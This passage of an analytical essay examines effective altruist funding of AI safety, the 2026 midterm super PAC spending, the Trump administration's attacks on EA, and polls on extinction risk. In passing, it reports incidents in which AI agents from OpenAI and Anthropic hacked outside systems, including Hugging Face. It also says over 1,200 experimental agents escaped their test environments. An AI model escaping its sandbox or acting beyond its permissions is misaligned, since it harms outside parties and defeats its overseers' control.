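Donors helped put extinction in the news. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 open letter that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers around the world covered it. But donors seem to have spent little on campaigning among the public. Gates (2026), who founded a group that does this work, describes such groups as "very underfunded compared to other parts" of the field in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates was appealing for money and had a reason to say so, but the complaint would be odd if donors were funding a propaganda campaign.

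### What the tallies count

In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt first put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. She used public grant records, mainly from Open Philanthropy but also from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the same money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, which is consistent with EA's own estimate of $5,000 per life saved.

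The total soon passed $1 billion, largely because she added the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, which she said the earlier data had omitted. Her explanation is preserved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks. The $665 million was the paper value of Buterin's 2021 gift to the institute. She was therefore adding money that one grantmaker had received to a list of money that other grantmakers had given away.

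In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion:

| Funder | Amount | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 million | A smaller grantmaker with EA ties |
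| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

The amount in the first line is too large to be past grants alone. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI grants reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and field-building. Adding these to the older total of about a third of a billion dollars gives at most about $850 million by the end of 2025, because the older total may already include some of the $168 million. Most of the rest must be the "over $1 billion" that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, which had two months left when Weiss-Blatt published her figure.

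Without that billion, the tally falls to about $1.9 billion. That removes slightly too much, because Coefficient Giving had already committed $352 million of the 2026 money in August alone. Adding it back gives about $2.2 billion. The Future of Life Institute figure also includes transfers between related bodies, which pay for no research until the recipient spends them. Even if the whole figure consisted of transfers, which is unlikely, removing it would still leave about $1.4 billion, not counting 2026.

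The corrections don't refute the claim that a few rich people pay for much of the field. Moskovitz and Tuna account for more than half of the total even when 2026 is excluded. Schmidt's inclusion, however, shows that the list covers large donors to AI safety whether or not they are effective altruists.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*. Its president, Aiden Buzzetti, writes that EA donors and people connected with Anthropic have "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. That is nearly all the foundation had given to any cause since 2014, a total that Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, puts at just over $4 billion. Roughly a fifth of that total went to AI safety. Much of the rest went to global health and farm animals,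 as Smith (2026) describes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In July 2026, the foundation announced $1 billion for the charities that GiveWell recommends.

In Bull Moose's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti goes further and describes the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". His summary puts the group's political donations at $611 million, about a tenth of that, so the description is true only if the rest, which includes money for malaria nets, also counts as support for left-wing causes. He also applies the same statistic, 99.8% to Democrats, to two different groups. In the summary it covers the entire donor class, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but in the press release it covers only Anthropic's founders,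 board and employees.

The $37.8 billion is a forecast. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Nobody yet knows what those shares will be worth when they are sold, or how much will go to AI safety.

Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to EA, put the giving of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion in 2025. This figure also doesn't measure what anyone spent on warnings about AI, though critics can fairly use it to show the movement's size. Coefficient Giving, the largest of the funders, committed $351 million to AI safety that year.

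### The 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its donors had a stake in AI policy. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

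By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future was struggling. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving. The group had even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

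Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from their opponents. The opponents include both AI safety groups and what Gage calls AI populists, who campaign against the industry's power, so the $44.4 million is not a measure of EA money. Some of that sum came from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic backed Public First, the main safety group, and announced a $20 million gift to its advocacy arm in February 2026. In October, Public First put another $3 million into supporting Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress.

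The industry's groups got little for their money. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and so did the super PACs' biggest bet of the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

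All 11 candidates targeted by two of the opposing groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, also lost. This is weaker evidence of the groups' influence than it seems, because Tomorrow Together was attacking Republicans in close races in a year when Democrats won their biggest victory in decades. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests.

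Those local contests are more informative because voters were deciding directly on AI's infrastructure. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that resentment of data centres also helped shape several larger races. Here too, the public's anger was not about the risk of extinction.

Political spending includes lobbying as well as super PACs. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying across all subjects, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Billionaires and large companies thus fund both sides of the argument over AI regulation. That doesn't excuse undisclosed influence by either side, but someone who rejects a safety researcher's warning because Moskovitz paid for it would have to reject Leading the Future's advertisements because of their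 funders, too, to be consistent.

### Funding as evidence

Grants are good evidence of who was able to work on a problem. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a small nonprofit laboratory, to help analyse the attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that such organisations "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

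Grants also affect which questions people study. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on keeping AI systems acting as their designers intend. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only the staff member who investigated it and one other person. A few people with a shared outlook can therefore very quickly change what a good part of the field works on.

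This can distort what the public hears even if every study is sound. A foundation that pays many people to look for dangers and few to look for reassurance will get more reports of danger. Medicine has a well-known version of this problem. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug trials funded by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other trials. Doctors responded to the problem by asking for trials to be registered in advance, failed trials to be published and data to be made available, rather than by assuming that every manufacturer-funded trial was false.

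The same approach works for much of AI safety. If Redwood reports that a model deceived its testers, another laboratory can run the test on the same model, and the result will not depend on who funded either test. Forecasts are harder to check because nobody can test in advance whether AI will escape human control in the next ten years. Readers therefore have to rely more on the forecaster's judgment, and it is reasonable to ask whether that person's friends, employer and funder all believe the same thing. Even then, readers can use the funding only to judge how far to trust the forecaster, not as a reason to expect the opposite outcome.

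AI safety funding also creates a conflict of interest that talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" tends to obscure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to AI safety if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, many researchers will soon depend on the fortunes of a company whose models they are supposed to criticise, which gives them a reason to go easy on it.

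## The 2026 government campaign against effective altruism, and whether AI safety is a fringe view

In September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies called for AI development to slow down after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Only Amodei had close ties to effective altruism, but the Trump administration directed much of its response at the movement.

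### From "hoax" to the White House memo

On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported. On social media he likened the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

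The department already had a grievance against Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

In the week of 21 September, a memo circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. According to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the adviser portrayed EA as a fringe, cultish group that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also covered abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not tie any of the moral issues directly to Amodei.

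A critic's views on shrimp don't affect whether an AI agent can break out of a test. The administration's argument about AI policy is that a slowdown would let China get ahead, and people can debate that without mentioning EA. Nolan and Forlini read the attacks as an attempt to discredit concerns about AI before Congress could pass laws based on them.

### Anthropic's ties to the movement

The memo lists Amodei among the people who built EA's network. He was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge and later advised Open Philanthropy, though he did not found the movement. Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was once married to William MacAskill. Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025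 to work on Claude's character too, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Askell said that EA was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member.

Anthropic's denials and its ties to effective altruism can both be true, because a person can stop using the name and keep the beliefs. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The denials are therefore poor evidence of what the company's leaders think.

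Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". That description fits its founders and first investors better than its later owners. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several venture capital firms, according to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Those investors want a return regardless of the founders' beliefs about the far future.

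### The Stanford Review's charge of coordination

The most detailed version of the "pipeline" charge came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

Wang's timeline starts on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills. Both men had received donations from Anthropic. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it. Encode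 AI had co-sponsored California's SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

Some of the links to EA are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, an EA grantmaker, from 2024 to 2025. Other links are weak. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley worked there. The article includes Hedley's colleague Steven Adler partly because he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress. Adler had also spent four years at OpenAI, much of it on safety, which explains his interest in AI safety at least as well.

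Shared funders and old forum accounts show that the organisers knew and agreed with one another, but to show premeditation, Wang would need something like messages or drafts from before 21 July. Lieu did not need Anthropic's money to take an interest in AI, since he had published a New York Times article about his fear of it in January 2023. The letter's signers were asking the government to slow down the companies that employed them.

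Wang also includes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old programmer who left Anthropic in early September, warning that the AI companies were gambling with human survival. More than 100 million people read his post within a day. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this network helped publicise his resignation. Goertzel builds AI himself, and the C in TESCREAL stands for his own philosophy.

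If Goertzel is right, readers who thought Coxon was a neutral engineer frightened by his work were misled, and his resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed. But it isn't evidence of bad faith, since Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and Coxon left two months before his shares vested.

### What AI researchers think

Whether a view is fringe depends on how many people hold it, which surveys can measure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One group estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Across several versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such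 outcomes at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The wording also mattered, since the median doubled to 10% when the team asked a different group about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. That makes no sense as a forecast, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The answers look more like rough expressions of unease than calculations. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has also received EA money, although it selected respondents by their publications and had no control over their answers.

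Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, is newer but much smaller. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. Most of those who agreed evidently did not get their concern from the safety movement's standard arguments. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with those arguments. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or only because worried people are more likely to read them.

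The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, but hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had no known EA funding and had just left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, did have links to EA funders. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, and EA-linked donors later backed LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. But he did not begin warning the public of extinction until 2023, six years after the first grant, and he gave the abilities of ChatGPT as his reason.

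Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is absurd. AI researchers disagree about the danger, but a worry that the other two winners share is not fringe.

### Polls and paid campaigns

The public is even more worried. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Most Harris voters (70%) and most Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

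The London firm Public First (not the American political group of the same name) carried out the poll on 13–15 September, when the administration's attacks had barely started. The poll therefore can't show that such fears had grown since the attacks began, though Nolan and Forlini cited it as a sign that they had.

Poll results also vary a great deal with the wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported in early June, before the Hugging Face hack, that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can be concerned about something because it would be terrible and still think it improbable, and a commenter on *Don’t worry,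 there’s still time to polarize it* criticised similar polls for this ambiguity. The 17% who told Politico's pollsters that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity probably didn't all mean it literally.

Even so, more than a quarter of voters is far too many for a fringe, and large majorities hold milder versions of the worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Americans do not share all the priorities of the safety field. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

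Americans' concern about human extinction from AI fell while safety groups were spending heavily and getting more coverage than ever before, which suggests that donors' money doesn't explain it. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, before the extinction statement, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. Publicity may already have affected that figure, because the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a pause only weeks earlier. The figure was 43% in November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported.

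Worry about AI ending humanity rose again in 2025 and 2026, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are worried, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. Trump's alliance with the AI industry is a likelier explanation for that gap than grants are, although the polls don't test either explanation.

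The case for donor influence is stronger in news coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In Britain, YouGov (2023) recorded a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, in the year newspapers covered the extinction statement. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the rise the statement caused. Donors can make stories about AI risk more prominent, but they did not cause the incident in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

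### Safety researchers against effective altruism

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, attacked EA five days before Trump's "hoax" remark. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the view that people should create as much total wellbeing as possible, no matter which species enjoys it. If AIs could feel more pleasure than people for the same energy, and could exist in far greater numbers, giving them nearly all resources would produce the most wellbeing. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers giving such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. He argues that a utilitarian who had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a cosmos of blissful AIs might accept some risk of human extinction. He calls utilitarians in AI companies an "insider threat" and suggests that the government might one day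 block their influence.

The reasoning holds for a strict total utilitarian, but Hendrycks has much less evidence that such people run AI companies. He relies on one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with morally superior AIs replacing humanity. He also cites the marriages and former housemates of Anthropic's leaders. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction. His alternative, "Eigenism", has people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to, which could also excuse indifference to strangers.

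Hendrycks shares the White House memo's dislike of putting machine minds before people, but he thinks effective altruists are not afraid enough of extinction, while the memo argues that they are too afraid of it. His center got most of its money from EA's largest funder, so his criticism of effective altruists counts against the idea that grants buy loyalty.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Steven Pinker, who had mocked the sums that donors spent on AI risk. The signers criticised Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The next day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the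 AI Industry to Stop It* that EA had become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that "humanists" should take the lead.

These attacks come from a small circle, since AI Frontiers has close ties to Hendrycks's center. Hendrycks also advises Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he is paid $1 a year and holds no shares. The attacks still show that people can fear extinction from AI and regard EA as part of the problem.

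### Singer and the critics on the left

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument about saving a drowning child helped to inspire EA, answered the administration in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) points out that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. This is a good reply to the charge that effective altruists care only about shrimp and hypothetical people, but it has no bearing on AI.

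Singer's argument from the movement's record is more relevant. He writes that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have since hacked outside systems. The hacking supports that warning, but not the much larger one about extinction. Singer also credits effective altruists with inspiring the company leaders who called for a slowdown. The memo's author made much the same claim about their influence, but meant it as an accusation.

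Critics on the left object to the movement's wealth and to how its members think about wealth. Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, argues that effective altruists treat giving as strategic investment, so donors look for measurable results within the economic system and never ask whether that system causes the harm. In Crary's account, this lets a billionaire count as one of history's great altruists without explaining where the money came from. Torres calls EA "a dangerous cult" and fears that Anthropic's IPO will bring it billions more.

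*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is closer to the memo in tone. It compares AI safety researchers to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. But Greenwood wants experienced safety engineers to do the work, through the kind of slow, boring process that produced the rules for drones. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also dismisses superintelligence, but he calls the conduct that led to the Hugging Face hack negligent.

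Other writers on the left now accept the fear of extinction. Truthdig, which had published the transcript of Gebru and Torres's talk, ran *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) in October. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there are rules to prevent grave harm.

The left and the administration therefore agree that EA has too much influence but disagree about its effect. Trump's officials say that it holds American AI back, while Torres says that it helped to create the companies racing ahead. EA donors' money has done some of both, but the two criticisms have incompatible remedies. Anthropic's self-imposed safety rules are a waste of time if the danger is a hoax, and much too lax if Torres is right.
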